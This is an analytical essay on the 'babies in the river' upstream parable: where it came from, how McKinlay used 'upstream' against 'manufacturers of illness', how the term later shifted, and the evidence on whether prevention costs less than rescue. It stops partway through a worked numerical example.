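# The upstream parable: babies in the river, and prevention versus rescue

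## What does the parable say, and who first told it?

In the upstream parable, people on a riverbank pull one drowning stranger after another out of the water. They are so busy that nobody walks up the river to learn why strangers keep arriving. Researchers in public health, the field that deals with the health of whole populations, took the words "upstream" and "downstream" from the story. Lawyers, social workers, community organisers and critics of charity tell it too, nearly always to argue for looking for the cause of a problem.

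The parable has no authorised text, and tellers change the victims, the rescuers and the ending. Public-health writers usually quote the version in *A Case For Refocusing Upstream* (McKinlay, 1975). The sociologist John McKinlay opened that paper with a story his friend Irving Zola, also a sociologist, used to tell about a physician trying to explain what practising medicine felt like. The physician stands beside a fast river and hears a drowning man cry out. He jumps in, pulls the man ashore and gives artificial respiration. Just as the man begins to breathe, the physician hears another cry and goes back in, and this repeats without end. He says he is so busy that he has no time "to see who the hell is upstream pushing them all in."

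The other common version is about a village and babies. In DePaul University's *Parable of the River*, a villager sees a baby in the water and swims out to save it. The next day there are two babies, the day after that four, then eight. The villagers build watchtowers, train swimmers and run rescue squads around the clock, and the priest blesses the work. In Connexions' *Upstream*, a nearly identical text, they also prepare formula, knit blankets and find foster homes. Eventually somebody asks who is throwing the babies in and proposes sending a team to find out. The elders reply that everyone is needed for the rescue and that the trip is too risky, so nobody goes. The village saves more babies every day, but the number who drown grows even faster.

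Nobody reaches the source in either version, but for different reasons. The physician suspects that somebody is pushing people in, but is too busy with rescues to go and look. The villagers have enough people to build towers and knit blankets, but decide not to look. The first version is therefore a complaint about overwork, while the second is an accusation against people who have become good at rescue and proud of it. Making the victims babies strengthens the accusation, because no listener can blame a baby for being careless near the water. DePaul's text ends with the concession that people should keep rescuing babies as well as ask why they are in the river, which the villagers' critics sometimes omit.

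### Pushed, thrown or fallen

In many other tellings, someone does go upstream. *Medical-Legal Partnerships Reinvigorate Systems Lawyering Using an Upstream Approach* (Mitchell and Chopp, 2023) begins with three friends who jump in to help and soon cannot keep up. One gathers branches and logs for a raft, which catches more people but still not all. Another heads for the path upstream while the other two shout that they need help. The physician Rishi Manchanda also describes three friends in the interview *Improvement Happens* (2014), but in his version the third has already left by the time the others notice. Manchanda calls a clinician who does the same an "upstreamist".

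These stories end when someone sets off upstream, so the listener never learns what the walker found, whether it could be fixed, or how many people drowned in the meantime. A partial exception is on the student public-health site Intervene Upstream, where the editor, Tettamanti, pairs a waterfall version of the parable with a sequel by Erin Knight. In the sequel, the observer looks up the river and sees some sturdy bridges and others with missing boards and flimsy railings. Most of the people in the water had been crossing the bad bridges.

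As Knight's bridges show, the verb used for how people end up in the river affects which remedy seems obvious. McKinlay's physician asks who is pushing them, and the villagers ask who is throwing them. Manchanda writes "who or what". Mitchell and Chopp's walker asks only how people are "getting into the river", and at Tettamanti's waterfall they fall. If somebody is pushing people in, the walker can try to stop that person, but if they fall through rotten planks, the obvious remedy is to repair the planks, and it takes a further question to find whoever let them rot. Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, regard the drift from "pushed" to "falling" as a serious loss, because McKinlay had particular pushers in mind, corporations that profit from products that make people ill.

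*Upstream* means at or near the source of a harm, before people are hurt. *Downstream* means at the point where the harm has already happened and somebody treats or rescues its victims one by one. *Prevention* is action that stops a harm from occurring, and *rescue* is help for those it has reached. These terms are hard to apply because writers use "upstream" to mean at least three things: earlier in time, larger in scale, and more political. An action can be upstream in one sense but not another. Vaccination comes before any illness, but a nurse gives it to one person at a time. A national hospital system is enormous and political, but its staff mostly treat people who are already ill or injured.

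McMahon (2021), in *Framing action to reduce health inequalities*, read 24 articles that used the metaphor and found that they meant different things by "upstream" action. Some meant regulation, such as smoke-free laws, others meant redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage, and others meant changing the relations of power between men and women. McMahon also reports an objection from Lundberg, who thinks the story was originally about *when* to act (before people are in the water) and that using it to sort small causes from large ones is misleading. This seems right about the story itself, but it fits McKinlay less well. McKinlay's paper, which made the word "upstream" popular, did not treat it as a synonym for "preventive", and classed most of the preventive medicine of the day as downstream because it worked on the habits of individuals.

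### The search for an author

The oldest known relative of the parable is a single sentence about illiteracy. Steer (2008), in *Semi-OT*, a query to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quoted a line from 1925 that compared the situation of the day to a man pulling victims from a river "while someone above is throwing them in." Goranson (2008), in a reply to *Semi-OT* the next day, identified the line as part of "An Illiteracy Program" by Charles McKenny. McKenny read the address in Washington in 1924, and it appeared in the proceedings of the National Education Association, an American teachers' body, and in the journal *School and Society*.

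This is strong evidence, with volume and page numbers that anyone can check, but only for the image, not the full story. McKenny's sentence has a rescuer, a stream of victims and a culprit higher up, but it lacks the growing numbers, the argument on the bank and the person who leaves. Nobody has shown that later tellers knew the sentence, though they could have, since Goranson lists a reprint in a 1966 anthology on basic education for disadvantaged adults, a few years before the full parable appears in print.

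Mitchell and Chopp quote a scholar of John Stoeckle's work who says that Stoeckle, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, was frequently using the upstream metaphor by the same year, 1966. The scholar writes of what "we came to call" the social origins of illness, which sounds like a colleague's memory. Such a memory may be accurate, but it may also apply a later word to an earlier idea. The memorial notice by Stoeckle's colleagues after his death in 2020, Harvard Medical School's *John D. Stoeckle*, has the same ambiguity. It describes early research on lung disease from beryllium, a metal then common in making fluorescent lights, in which Stoeckle argued for policies to keep workers from breathing it at all. His colleagues call this a search for "upstream" causes, but the word is theirs. The evidence lacks a text by Stoeckle from the 1960s with a river in it, and he could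 have spoken of upstream causes for years without telling the story of the drowning men.

Zola has a better claim, though it is weaker than it first appears. McKinlay's first footnote gives the source of the story as a talk by Zola in 1970 to the United Ostomy Association, a group for people living with a surgical opening for bodily waste. The blogger Terence Eden looked for the talk and, in *What's the origin of the phrase "we shouldn't just be pulling people..."?* (2021), reported finding a 1972 article with a similar title. A note in the article describes it as Zola's address to the association's convention in Boston on August 29, 1970, but the article doesn't mention the river. Eden then asked a past president of the association for a copy of the original talk, without success.

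Zola may have told the story aloud and cut it for print; the article's note thanks several people for editorial suggestions. Or McKinlay may have heard it from Zola in conversation and cited the most relevant talk available. McKinlay was a friend and had no evident reason to invent the credit, so Zola probably told the story somewhere, but that would not make him its author. According to McKinlay, Zola was repeating the words of a physician, whom the paper does not name and who may have been a real acquaintance or a character in a joke. The physician could have been Stoeckle, a Boston doctor who wrote with sociologists, since Zola taught at Brandeis University, just outside the city, but this is a guess that no document supports.

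The earliest full telling with a firm date is in the 1971 record of the US Congress. Eden found it there in a passage about Reginald Lourie, whom the record describes as chairman of the President's Commission on the Mental Health of Children. Several men see a child drowning and rush in to save him. While giving artificial respiration, they notice two more children, then four, then eight, then sixteen. They call for help and form a human chain. Finally, one man breaks away and walks upriver. When the others yell that he has to help, he answers "The hell with that" and says he is going to see who is pushing the children in.

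The passage reports Lourie in the third person, so the wording may belong to whoever was repeating the story. But the date is solid, and it puts the whole plot in print four years before McKinlay's paper. The passage also differs from McKinlay's version in almost every detail: it has children instead of men, a crowd instead of a lone doctor, doubling numbers, and somebody who actually leaves. If McKinlay's footnote is right, these two very different versions date from within a year or so of each other, which suggests the story was already going around by word of mouth. Eden also mentions that possibility, without taking a side.

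McKinlay's paper first appeared in 1975 in *Applying Behavioral Science to Cardiovascular Risk*, a volume that the American Heart Association published from a conference. One of the paper's notes cites job advertisements in the *New York Times* of May 26, 1974, so McKinlay was still working on it around then. Many later writers date the paper to 1979, the year of a reprint, perhaps because copies of the original were hard to find for decades.

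### Alinsky and Tutu

Saul Alinsky, a Chicago community organiser, is one of two famous men often credited with the parable, though in his case the attribution comes from other people's books. The criminologist Stanley Cohen credited him when retelling the story in *Visions of Social Control* (1985). In Cohen's version, a fisherman jumps in to save one body after another until, at the tenth, he ignores the man in the water and runs upstream. An onlooker demands to know why he isn't rescuing the man. This is the harshest version, since the fisherman leaves someone he can see to drown. Cohen acknowledged that the choice was hard, and Aviram (2020), in *What Were "They" Thinking, and Does it Matter?*, quotes his admission that sociology drew him upstream while "my pragmatism directs me to the drowning bodies".

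Tettamanti's waterfall version is also credited to Alinsky. Tettamanti's site cites another website, which cites a book by Shelden and Macallair, which credits Alinsky. Eden looked briefly through Alinsky's writings and did not find the story. The only hint of an early date is a comment under Eden's post, from a reader who remembered a psychology professor saying in about 1975 that Alinsky had retold the story in the mid-1950s. This is a secondhand memory from half a century ago, and even this reader thought Alinsky had got the story from someone else. Still, Alinsky made a living by talking to audiences and could have told the story at meetings without putting it in his books, so the attribution is unproven but not refuted.

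The case for Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, is much weaker. Mitchell and Chopp end their article with a sentence attributed to Tutu, which says that people must at some point stop just pulling others out of the river and find out why they are falling in. Eden first met the saying in a book about data processing, next to Tutu's photograph, and found respectable foundations repeating it. None of the sources Eden checked gave a place or a date. Tutu's speeches and writings survive in fairly complete archives, and Eden reports nothing in them that resembles the line, so in his case the absence is some evidence against the attribution. Eden guesses that somebody attached Tutu's name to the saying in the early 2010s. A remark from those years could not be the origin of the story, which had been in print in America since at least 1971. Another of Eden's readers had learned it as an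 old African tale, and a third replied that oral traditions may begin when someone credits a modern invention to one.

So the author is unknown, and McKinlay helped spread the story. McKinlay also gave public health the adjectives "upstream" and "downstream", and credited the story to Zola, as later books such as Dan Heath's *Upstream* (2020) do. But the babies who arrive in twos, fours and eights, and the rescuer who walks away while the others shout, look much more like the story Lourie was telling in 1971 than like McKinlay's exhausted physician. Most people who tell the popular version probably got it from sources that don't trace back to McKinlay's paper.

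## What did McKinlay mean by "upstream", and how did public health change it?

The organisers of a conference on heart disease had asked McKinlay to review the social causes of the disease. He said he could have talked about families or neighbourhoods, but he chose the largest and most remote level, the economy and the companies that dominate it. Social scientists were already writing about who profits from health care, but McKinlay thought hardly any of them had asked who profits from illness.

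McKinlay drew two lessons from Zola's story. The first was that most of the money and effort in health goes downstream, into what he called tinkering with one disease after another. He conceded that this work does short-term good and that somebody must meet people's immediate needs. But the work would never end while people kept ending up in the river, so the second lesson was that health workers should study who was pushing people in. He called the pushers *manufacturers of illness*, meaning people and organisations that produce goods or services and, as an inevitable by-product, disease and death.

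"By-product" is a milder word than "pushing", which usually implies intent. A cereal company's aim is to sell cereal, but McKinlay still held such companies morally responsible for the harm. He argued that the risks of food additives were well known and that companies took them because it was profitable.

McKinlay thought health workers were losing to these companies for two reasons. First, health workers arrive late, since a smoker already has the habit by the time a doctor tells them to stop. Second, the companies are better at applied psychology. They tell people in advertisements that good parents give their children sweets and that attractive men smoke, so a doctor who asks someone to give up the product seems to be asking them to give up being a good parent or an attractive man. McKinlay pointed out that the conference had met to discuss how behavioural science might undo habits it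 had helped to create.

McKinlay's main example was food, then a $161 billion industry in the United States that spent $2 billion a year on advertising. Coca-Cola alone spent $71 million in 1971. The average American adult ate 126 pounds of sugar a year. Baking companies refined fourteen nutrients out of flour, put some of them back in synthetic form and sold the result as "enriched". Much of this came from a single magazine article and from witnesses at Senate hearings. McKinlay also overreached when he wrote that people in poor countries who ate no sugar never got diabetes, heart disease or cancer. His argument depends more on the advertising figures, which show how much companies spent to create habits that health workers were then employed to change.

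McKinlay also argued that health campaigns blame people for their own illnesses. Many of these people had little choice about losing a job, doing dangerous work or falling ill, he argued, but others hold them responsible, then set up services for them and treat those services as proof of society's kindness. In the parable's terms, people are pushed into the river and then blamed for not being able to swim. Campaigners were puzzled that poor people so often ignored health advice, but McKinlay thought ignoring it was reasonable, because someone who may lose their home has more urgent worries than a balanced diet. He also mocked efforts to calm "Type A" personalities, the competitive and impatient people whom doctors then thought prone to heart attacks, when job advertisements were asking for "aggressive self-starters".

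A weak link in this argument is McKinlay's claim that the corporations pushing people into the river also build the health services that treat them. He makes this claim early in the paper, but later writes that "we" or "the system" builds the services. His best example of company money going downstream is about $18 million in research subsidies from the tobacco industry to the American Medical Association, which in 1965 had taken a position favourable to tobacco. These subsidies seem to have been meant more to win the association's support than to provide health services.

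### Why most prevention is downstream

McKinlay drew the argument as a diagram of three stages joined by arrows. The activities of the manufacturers of illness lead to risky behaviour, which leads to disease and death. Under the stages he named the kind of work that acts on each, with "political-economic" under the first, "preventive" under the second and "curative" under the third. For example, a company advertises cigarettes, somebody takes up smoking, and years later the smoker gets lung cancer. A law against cigarette advertising acts on the first stage, a class for people who want to quit acts on the second, and surgery acts on the third.

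The diagram shows why McKinlay counted most preventive medicine as downstream, although the doctors who practised it saw themselves as the alternative to endless treatment. Like surgery, it works on the person in the water and does nothing about the company. By this standard, a school lesson that persuades fifteen-year-olds never to start smoking is still mostly downstream, even though it comes decades before any tumour. McKinlay would also say that a health department had hardly moved upstream if it shifted half its hospital budget into leaflets about exercise, though most people would call that going upstream.

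The diagram also allows only one starting point, a manufacturer. That was a fair simplification for a talk about heart disease, cigarettes and sugar, but it caused problems once people began applying "upstream" to other subjects.

### A tax on advertising, and a circle

McKinlay made three sets of proposals. The most detailed was a tax that would make companies pay towards health in proportion to their advertising spending, at a ratio based on an independent estimate of the product's harm. For cigarettes he suggested 3-to-1. A company that spent $1 million on advertising would have to pay $3 million towards health and could deduct neither sum from its taxable income, so the campaign would cost it $4 million. For products he considered mostly useless but less harmful, such as nasal sprays and painkillers, he suggested 1-to-1, which would make the same campaign cost $2 million. He gave no ratio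 for soft drinks, but at these two rates Coca-Cola would have owed either $213 million or $71 million on its $71 million of advertising.

The tax applies to advertising rather than the product, so a company that could sell cigarettes without advertising would owe nothing. The more the tax reduced advertising, the less money it would raise, so any health body funded by it would have a reason to hope the advertisements continued. McKinlay noted a similar conflict at the American Cancer Society, which had not supported federal action against cigarette commercials for fear of annoying the television networks that gave it free airtime. To avoid such conflicts, he proposed passing the money through a government agency, which would share it between research institutions and consumer groups.

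McKinlay wanted to know who was lobbying whom, by what methods and with what results. He wondered about limits like those proposed for campaign contributions, but said he was "at a loss" for a specific recommendation. He said that schools and public education campaigns told people how to behave but almost never told them about the companies. He asked how many Americans knew that their Thanksgiving turkey might come from the Greyhound bus company and their potatoes from Boeing. He did not object to teaching people healthier habits if it worked, but he wanted them to learn about the companies too, and hoped that public anger would then restrain the lobbyists.

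These proposals are circular. A legislature would have to pass the tax despite the companies' lobbying, public education was supposed to weaken that lobbying, and McKinlay suggested using the tax to pay for the education. The tax could still be a good idea, but the 1975 paper explains who is pushing people into the river much better than it explains how to stop them.

### From companies to conditions

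McKinlay later loosened the term. In *Paradigmatic obstacles to improving the health of populations* (1998), he again divided health work into three levels. Downstream meant treating people who were already ill, and "midstream" meant prevention among people at risk. Upstream now meant "healthy public policy", that is, action by governments and institutions on a whole population. For the lack of exercise among older adults, for example, the upstream remedies included tax incentives for people who are physically active. For high blood pressure, most of the effort went into finding and treating the 2.5 per cent of people with the highest readings, but McKinlay wanted social policies that would lower everyone's pressure a little.

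Neither example has a company pushing people into the river. The three levels resemble the old diagram, but the first now covers what governments should do for people instead of what companies do to them. McKinlay had also grown more cautious about neglecting rescue, and warned that putting all resources upstream would be as distorted as the existing arrangement.

Other writers applied "upstream" to the *social determinants of health*, the living conditions, such as income, housing and work, that shape who falls ill. In 2008, a World Health Organization commission distinguished these conditions from the forces that produce them, and blamed those forces on poor policies, unfair economic arrangements and bad politics. According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, later policy debates mostly covered the conditions and left out the forces behind them.

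The 24 articles that McMahon reviewed show how far the word had spread by 2020. McMahon searched one medical database for papers on health inequality with "upstream" in the title or abstract, followed citations from papers already known, and kept those in which the metaphor was central to an argument about what to do. Because these are the richest examples that one reader found, proportions among them are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

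Ten of the articles argued for particular policies or programmes: four for regulation, four for redistribution and two for programmes that deal with relations of power. The other fourteen used "upstream" to describe a way of working. In five, it meant political skill and advocacy, such as teaching medical students to campaign. In three, it meant letting local communities take the lead, and in two, studying how institutions change as systems. In the last four, it meant accepting more kinds of research evidence, because controlled trials suit small programmes better than large reforms. Only the four articles on regulation come close to McKinlay's original target, and even a smoke-free law restricts the smoker more directly than the cigarette company.

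### What people hear in the story

All of those authors were academics who had chosen the metaphor. For *Working ‘upstream’ to reduce social inequalities in health*, McMahon (2021) sought other people's views by telling 18 interviewees the river story and asking each what it meant for reducing health inequalities. The interviewees belonged to a research partnership in the north of England with that goal, and included researchers, students, health and council workers, and members of the public who advised the project.

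Six said it meant improving people's material and social conditions. Five said it meant making sure everyone could reach and benefit from health services, for example by dealing with language barriers or travel costs. Five said it meant early prevention aimed at groups at risk, and one of these flatly rejected the idea that changing an individual's lifestyle was downstream. The remaining two could not connect the story with any way of working. One of them thought mostly about the rescuer, who would either collapse from exhaustion or walk away for their own good.

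Only three of the 18 knew the academic use of the term, and all three were in the first group. Many of the others thought that poverty and government policy mattered, and six of the ten who had given narrower readings mentioned such causes later, but the story had not prompted them to. *Translating aspirational ideas from academia to practice*, a conference abstract by McMahon, Gabbay and colleagues about the same research, concludes that the parable is so ambiguous that people fit it to what they already believe. The participants were few and had volunteered, but their shared project was reducing health inequality, so the general public seems unlikely to get closer to McKinlay's meaning unaided.

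People understand "upstream" better when somebody explains it. In *We Need a Ground Crew for Environmental Health*, Lindland, Volmert and Haydon (2014) tested a version of the metaphor on Americans for the American Public Health Association. It left out the drowning people and said that everybody lives downstream from conditions that no individual can control, and that specialists are needed to work upstream. People who heard it talked less about personal responsibility for health and more about prevention and the environment. The researchers advised giving concrete examples of how an upstream condition causes a downstream illness, and avoiding examples about dirty water, which made people think the whole subject was river pollution. The results suggest that the metaphor can work as a teaching aid. But the tested version didn't mention a company or any other culprit, so the study doesn't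 show that the public would understand McKinlay's accusation from the metaphor.

### From "pushed" to "falling"

Van Schalkwyk and colleagues want to restore McKinlay's accusation against companies. They study the *commercial determinants of health*, meaning how companies' products, marketing and lobbying affect who becomes ill, and they regard McKinlay as a forerunner of the field. They cite an estimate that the products of four industries (tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels) account for at least a third of the world's preventable deaths each year. They object to the word "falling" in the parable partly because it makes the victims look careless.

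They also criticize McKinlay's own image. A river is natural, so the story makes the danger look natural too, and the only thing companies can do in it is push people in. But the dangers are things like laws, prices, shops and habits, which people made and which companies help to shape. They therefore suggest imagining a canal instead. They add that a push is visible, unlike lobbying, which happens in private, and that seeing someone pushed into a river wouldn't make anyone think of restricting advertising.

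The canal suits a subject like alcohol better than the river does, because somebody decided who may sell alcohol, where and at what price. The claim about the verb is less secure. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues cite experiments in which people leaned towards social reform after reading about crime as a "virus" and towards tougher policing after reading about it as a "beast", but none that compares "pushed" with "falling". McMahon's article prints the story in McKinlay's words, including the pushing. If the interviewees heard that version, the pushing made little impression on them. One described the aim as stopping people from "jumping in the river".

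One of the articles they criticise for its wording is also evidence against their argument. Dorfman and Krasnow (2013), in *Public Health and Media Advocacy*, write of people who "fall into the river", but their subject is how to use the news to put pressure on lawmakers, a method that grew out of campaigns on tobacco and alcohol. As an example of a good quotation, they give one from Kelly Brownell of Yale, who compared food marketing to a tidal wave and public health's response to swimming lessons. McKinlay made the same complaint in 1975, and Dorfman and Krasnow repeat it even though they change his verb.

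*Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* (Campbell, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of the drift. In it, people have "fallen in", and the actions furthest upstream are those that deal with the unequal distribution of power, resources and wealth. This definition is political, but it no longer mentions companies. One of the paper's two examples is a trial in Barcelona that gave poor households a minimum income. The other is a legal minimum price for alcohol, which does affect an industry McKinlay would have named. Unlike his tax, however, a minimum price leaves the extra money from each bottle with the sellers.

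### Earlier, or larger?

If Lundberg is right that the story was about when to act, sorting causes by size was always a mistake. Campbell and colleagues also say that the metaphor originally referred to prevention.

Some of McKinlay's text supports this. The first reason he gave for the health workers' defeat was that they arrive after the damage is done, and his diagram runs forward in time, from the advertisement to the habit to the disease. But timing was not his only criterion, because he said explicitly that prevention like the lesson for fifteen-year-olds was mostly downstream, even though it comes early. He also said at the outset that he was passing over families and neighbourhoods for larger forces. McMahon notes that Lundberg was working from a version in which people fall rather than being pushed, which leaves little in the story besides timing.

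In 1975, McKinlay called an action upstream if it restrained whoever was causing the harm, so a large programme could still be downstream. He would have called a national campaign urging everyone to eat less sugar downstream, because it leaves the sugar companies alone. By 1998 his definition was much closer to one based on size, so people who use the word for large-scale policy can fairly cite McKinlay, though not the 1975 paper they usually cite.

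### Harms that nobody profits from

The 1975 meaning works well for tobacco, where a company sells the thing that kills people and spends money to keep them buying it, but not for harms that nobody gains from. Inherited disorders and malaria have no manufacturer to put at the start of the diagram. McKinlay's later example, inactivity, fits only slightly better. One could blame carmakers or television companies, but they don't sell inactivity the way a cigarette company sells cigarettes, and a 3-to-1 tax on their advertising seems unlikely to get many older people walking.

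The canal helps with some of these cases, because people can be responsible for a hazard without profiting from it. For example, a council that leaves tenants in damp flats does not profit from their asthma. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues allow for this when they warn that attention to companies must not obscure governments' failure to act. But once "upstream" includes government neglect, it again covers much of what writers on social determinants mean by it, so the return to McKinlay's 1975 meaning is only partial.

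It would be clearer to use "manufacturers of illness" only for businesses whose ordinary sales make people ill, and to name the upstream cause in other cases, such as a housing policy, a low wage or a mosquito. The four industries account for at least a third of preventable deaths, which is enough to justify McKinlay's anger. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues think the full commercial toll is much higher, because the estimate leaves out lead, firearms, gambling, pesticides and opioids, but they do not suggest that companies cause all the remaining deaths.

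## Is it true that prevention beats rescue?

A rescuer who goes upstream to stop the drownings assumes that they have one source, that someone can find and stop it, that stopping it costs less than rescuing people forever, and that the other rescuers can manage with one person fewer. The story makes these assumptions easy to believe, because a river flows one way and nobody in the village has to pay for anything, but any of them can be false for a real disease.

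### One source, or many?

Epidemiologists often call a cause close to a disease *proximal* and one far from it *distal*. In the parable, distal causes are upstream. Frakt, in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, gives the example of income, a distal cause that doesn't harm the body directly but influences where people live and work.

In *Proximal, distal, and the politics of causation* (2008), the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued that the terms "proximal" and "distal" confuse distance, time, level (anything from a cell to a whole society) and causal strength. "Proximal" began as a term in anatomy, where the elbow is proximal to the wrist because it is nearer the centre of the body. Geologists and others later used such words for time, and physics, in which many forces weaken with distance, encouraged the idea that nearer causes are stronger. Calling poverty a distal cause of heart disease could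 therefore mean that it is remote, that it happened long ago, that it operates on a large scale or that it matters less. None of these implies the others. For example, a decision in Washington can be the main reason that somebody a thousand miles away has no doctor.

Krieger's main example was a cigarette. It carries nicotine and carcinogens deep into the lungs, and it is also a very profitable product that depends on advertising, taxes, farm workers and trade agreements. Both are true at the same moment, so Krieger argued that the levels exist together and do not follow one another like stretches of a river. People who keep searching further upstream may also forget that somebody profits from the cigarette and will fight any attempt to restrict it. Krieger wanted campaigns to work on several levels at once, and proposed replacing "proximal" and "distal" with talk of "levels, pathways, and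 power". Frakt adds that causes, unlike a river, can run both ways, since income affects where people live and where they live affects what they can earn.

Krieger is right that the tobacco company is no more distant a cause of cancer than the smoke. But any one smoker who gets cancer still saw the advertisements before starting to smoke, and started years before getting the disease. McKinlay's diagram of company, habit and disease shows that order well enough.

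Ross and Kendler (2023), in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, accept many of Krieger's criticisms, including that proximal causes aren't always stronger than distal ones and that causal order differs from order in space or time. But they want to keep "proximal" and "distal" for cases where one cause works through another, and they think Krieger's alternative, "levels", is even vaguer. They call something a cause if changing it would change the outcome. By this definition, social conditions are sometimes upstream of biology and sometimes not.

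Cholera fits the parable. Poor people catch it more often because they lack clean water, so the water supply is upstream of the infection. In a simple model of stomach cancer that Ross and Kendler discuss, eating a lot of processed meat raises the risk whatever genes a person has, and certain genes raise it whatever the person eats. Neither cause works through the other, so neither is upstream. In children's education, biology can even be upstream of a social cause. Some studies find that parents' genes affect how far their children get in school even when the children did not inherit those genes, apparently because the genes influence the kind of home the parents create. The home is easier to change than the genes, even though it is closer to the outcome.

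The assumption of a single source is therefore often false, but prevention can work without it. If people enter the river from two bridges, repairing one still saves everyone who would have fallen from it. Prevention needs at least one cause that somebody can change, and the best one to change may be close to where the rescuers are.

### Finding the source and stopping it

Ross and Kendler's definition makes the search easier because researchers only have to show that changing a law changes how many people fall ill, without tracing every step from the law to a damaged cell. They also argue that upstream causes can be easier to stop. Tobacco smoke contains many carcinogens, which damage cells in many ways, so developing a treatment for each kind of damage would take far more work than introducing a few policies that reduce smoking. They cite evidence that restricting the marketing and availability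 of alcohol does more against alcoholism than treating drinkers one at a time.

But a preventable cause of harm may persist for years. In *Return on investment of public health interventions*, Masters, Anwar and colleagues (2017) blame commercial opposition and benefits that are spread thinly across the population. A measure may save many lives in a country while lowering each voter's risk so little that hardly anyone votes for it. The same obstacle made McKinlay's proposals circular.

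### What prevention costs

In 2008, candidates for the American presidency promised that prevention would save large sums on health care. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* article *Does Preventive Care Save Money?*, Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein (2008) checked this promise against a registry of published studies. They used 599 articles from 2000 to 2005, which contained 1,500 cost-effectiveness estimates, 279 for preventive measures and 1,221 for treatments. Each estimate was the extra cost of a preventive measure or treatment divided by the extra *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) it produced. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, or a longer period in worse health.

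Only about a fifth of the preventive measures saved money. Newhouse (2020), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, reports that about 60 per cent had a net cost below $100,000 per QALY, a common American limit for good value, and another 10 per cent cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The last 10 per cent cost more than that or made people's health worse. Treatments varied widely too, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that the opportunities for efficient spending were "roughly equal for prevention and treatment".

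Prevention can cost more than rescue for each life saved, because it also has to be provided to people who would have been fine without it. Suppose a $100 check-up saves one life for every 5,000 people who have it, and a $100,000 operation saves half the patients who have it. Saving one life then takes 5,000 check-ups, which cost $500,000, or an average of two operations, which cost $200,000.

Newhouse calculates from a study of about 1.7 million mammograms that 116 of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer get an abnormal result, and that 111 of those 116 don't have cancer. Those 111 women still need further tests, which cost money and can cause harm. Screening only people at high risk reduces the share of abnormal results that are false alarms. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that cholesterol drugs are much better value for people likely to develop heart disease.

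Prevention can still be worth paying for even if it doesn't save money. Newhouse compares it to insurance, which people buy without expecting to make a profit. In *Can Prevention Save Money?*, Baicker and Chandra (2025) object that people expect prevention to improve health *and* save money, but expect treatment only to improve health at a reasonable price.

Cohen and colleagues' study is also a poor test of what McKinlay meant by going upstream. The *Los Angeles Times* (2009) described the study's preventive measures as taking place in the doctor's office, and McKinlay would have called most of them downstream.

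### Newer evidence

The findings for measures aimed at individuals have hardly changed. *Quantifying the case for prevention* (Owen and Taylor, 2026) cites an analysis of public health measures recommended by NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on value for money. Seventy-five per cent were good value at £20,000 per QALY, but only 21 per cent saved money, almost the same share as in the American study.

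Laws and national programmes seem to do better. Masters and colleagues reviewed 52 studies from rich countries and found a median return of 14.3 to 1, meaning each pound spent was recovered along with another £14.30 in benefits. The median was 4.1 for local programmes and 27.2 for national ones. For legislation it was 46.5, but that figure comes from two American estimates in a single paper: 55 to 1 for a tax on sugary drinks, and 38 to 1 for ending the tax deduction on advertising unhealthy food to children. The second policy is close to McKinlay's 1975 idea of making companies pay for their advertising out of taxed income. *A Scoping Review on the Economic Impacts of Healthy Ageing Promotion* (2025) similarly found savings in all 12 of its studies of regulation, while most of the programmes it covered were worth their cost but didn't save money.

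This pattern makes sense because a law costs roughly the same to pass whether it protects a thousand people or a million. Screening is expensive because it has to reach many people to save one, but that matters much less for a law.

The exact ratios are less trustworthy. Masters and colleagues think it likely that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The returns ranged from a loss of 21 to 1 for giving flu vaccine to healthy workers to a gain of 221 to 1 for removing lead paint, and the weaker studies tended to give the most extreme figures. "Return" also means different things in different studies. Turner, Hori and colleagues reviewed 118 studies in *Analyses of the return on investment of public health interventions* (2023) and found that some counted only money saved, such as avoided medical bills, while others also put a price on health itself.

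Treatment also looks profitable when health is given a price. Masters and colleagues cite an estimate that the NHS produces one QALY for every additional £13,000 it spends. At the government's value of £60,000 per QALY, that is a return of about 3.6 to 1 (the paper gives 3.16, apparently a slip). This return doesn't show that hospitals save the taxpayer money, so Masters and colleagues go too far when they call most public health measures "cost saving" based on such ratios.

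Martin, Lomas and Claxton made a more direct comparison in *Is an ounce of prevention worth a pound of cure?* (2020). They estimated what extra money achieved in two English budgets in 2013/14: local councils' public health grant and local NHS bodies' spending on health care. This is hard to measure because the government sends more money to places with sicker people, so a naive comparison could suggest that public health spending causes deaths. But when the government changes its funding formula, it phases the change in slowly, which leaves some councils with much more or less money than they need according to the formula. Martin and colleagues used these gaps, along with differences in local prices, to separate the effect of the money from the effect of need.

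They found that an extra QALY cost about £3,800 through the public health grant and about £13,500 through NHS care. The estimates are imprecise. In the cautious version of the analysis, another £1 billion would produce about 206,000 QALYs through public health (95 per cent confidence interval 37,000 to 376,000) and 67,000 through health care (21,000 to 113,000). Still, public health did better in at least 94 per cent of simulations based on these estimates.

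This is good evidence for moving some money from care to public health, but the two budgets are not purely rescue and prevention. Councils spent about £800 million of their £2.5 billion on drug and alcohol services, which include treatment, and the NHS budget paid for preventive drugs such as blood pressure pills. The result also applies only to spending a little more or less than England did. The average council spent £53 per person on public health, while local NHS bodies spent £1,152 per person on care. With so much already going to care, moving a little of it to public health could easily be worthwhile even if moving half would be a disaster.

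England has cut its public health grant, which funds prevention, by 28 per cent per person in real terms since 2015/16, according to *The public health ethics and economics of prioritizing prevention and equity* (2025). Impatience may be part of the reason, since many politicians will have left office by the time the benefits arrive. The wait isn't especially long, though, and is short enough for most patients. *Payment mechanisms to improve prevention spending in health care settings* (2026) cites research in which most of the benefits of public health spending had arrived after five years and almost all after eight.

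### How likely must the fence be?

Whether the rescuers can spare someone depends on how many they send, how long the trip takes and how likely it is to work. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose 20 people a day enter the river and ten rescuers save one each, so ten people drown every day. One rescuer leaves for 30 days to try to build a fence upstream, and 30 more people die in the meantime. If the fence then keeps everyone out for a year, it saves the ten people a day whom the rescuers would have missed, or 3,650 in all. (The other ten a day would have survived anyway.)

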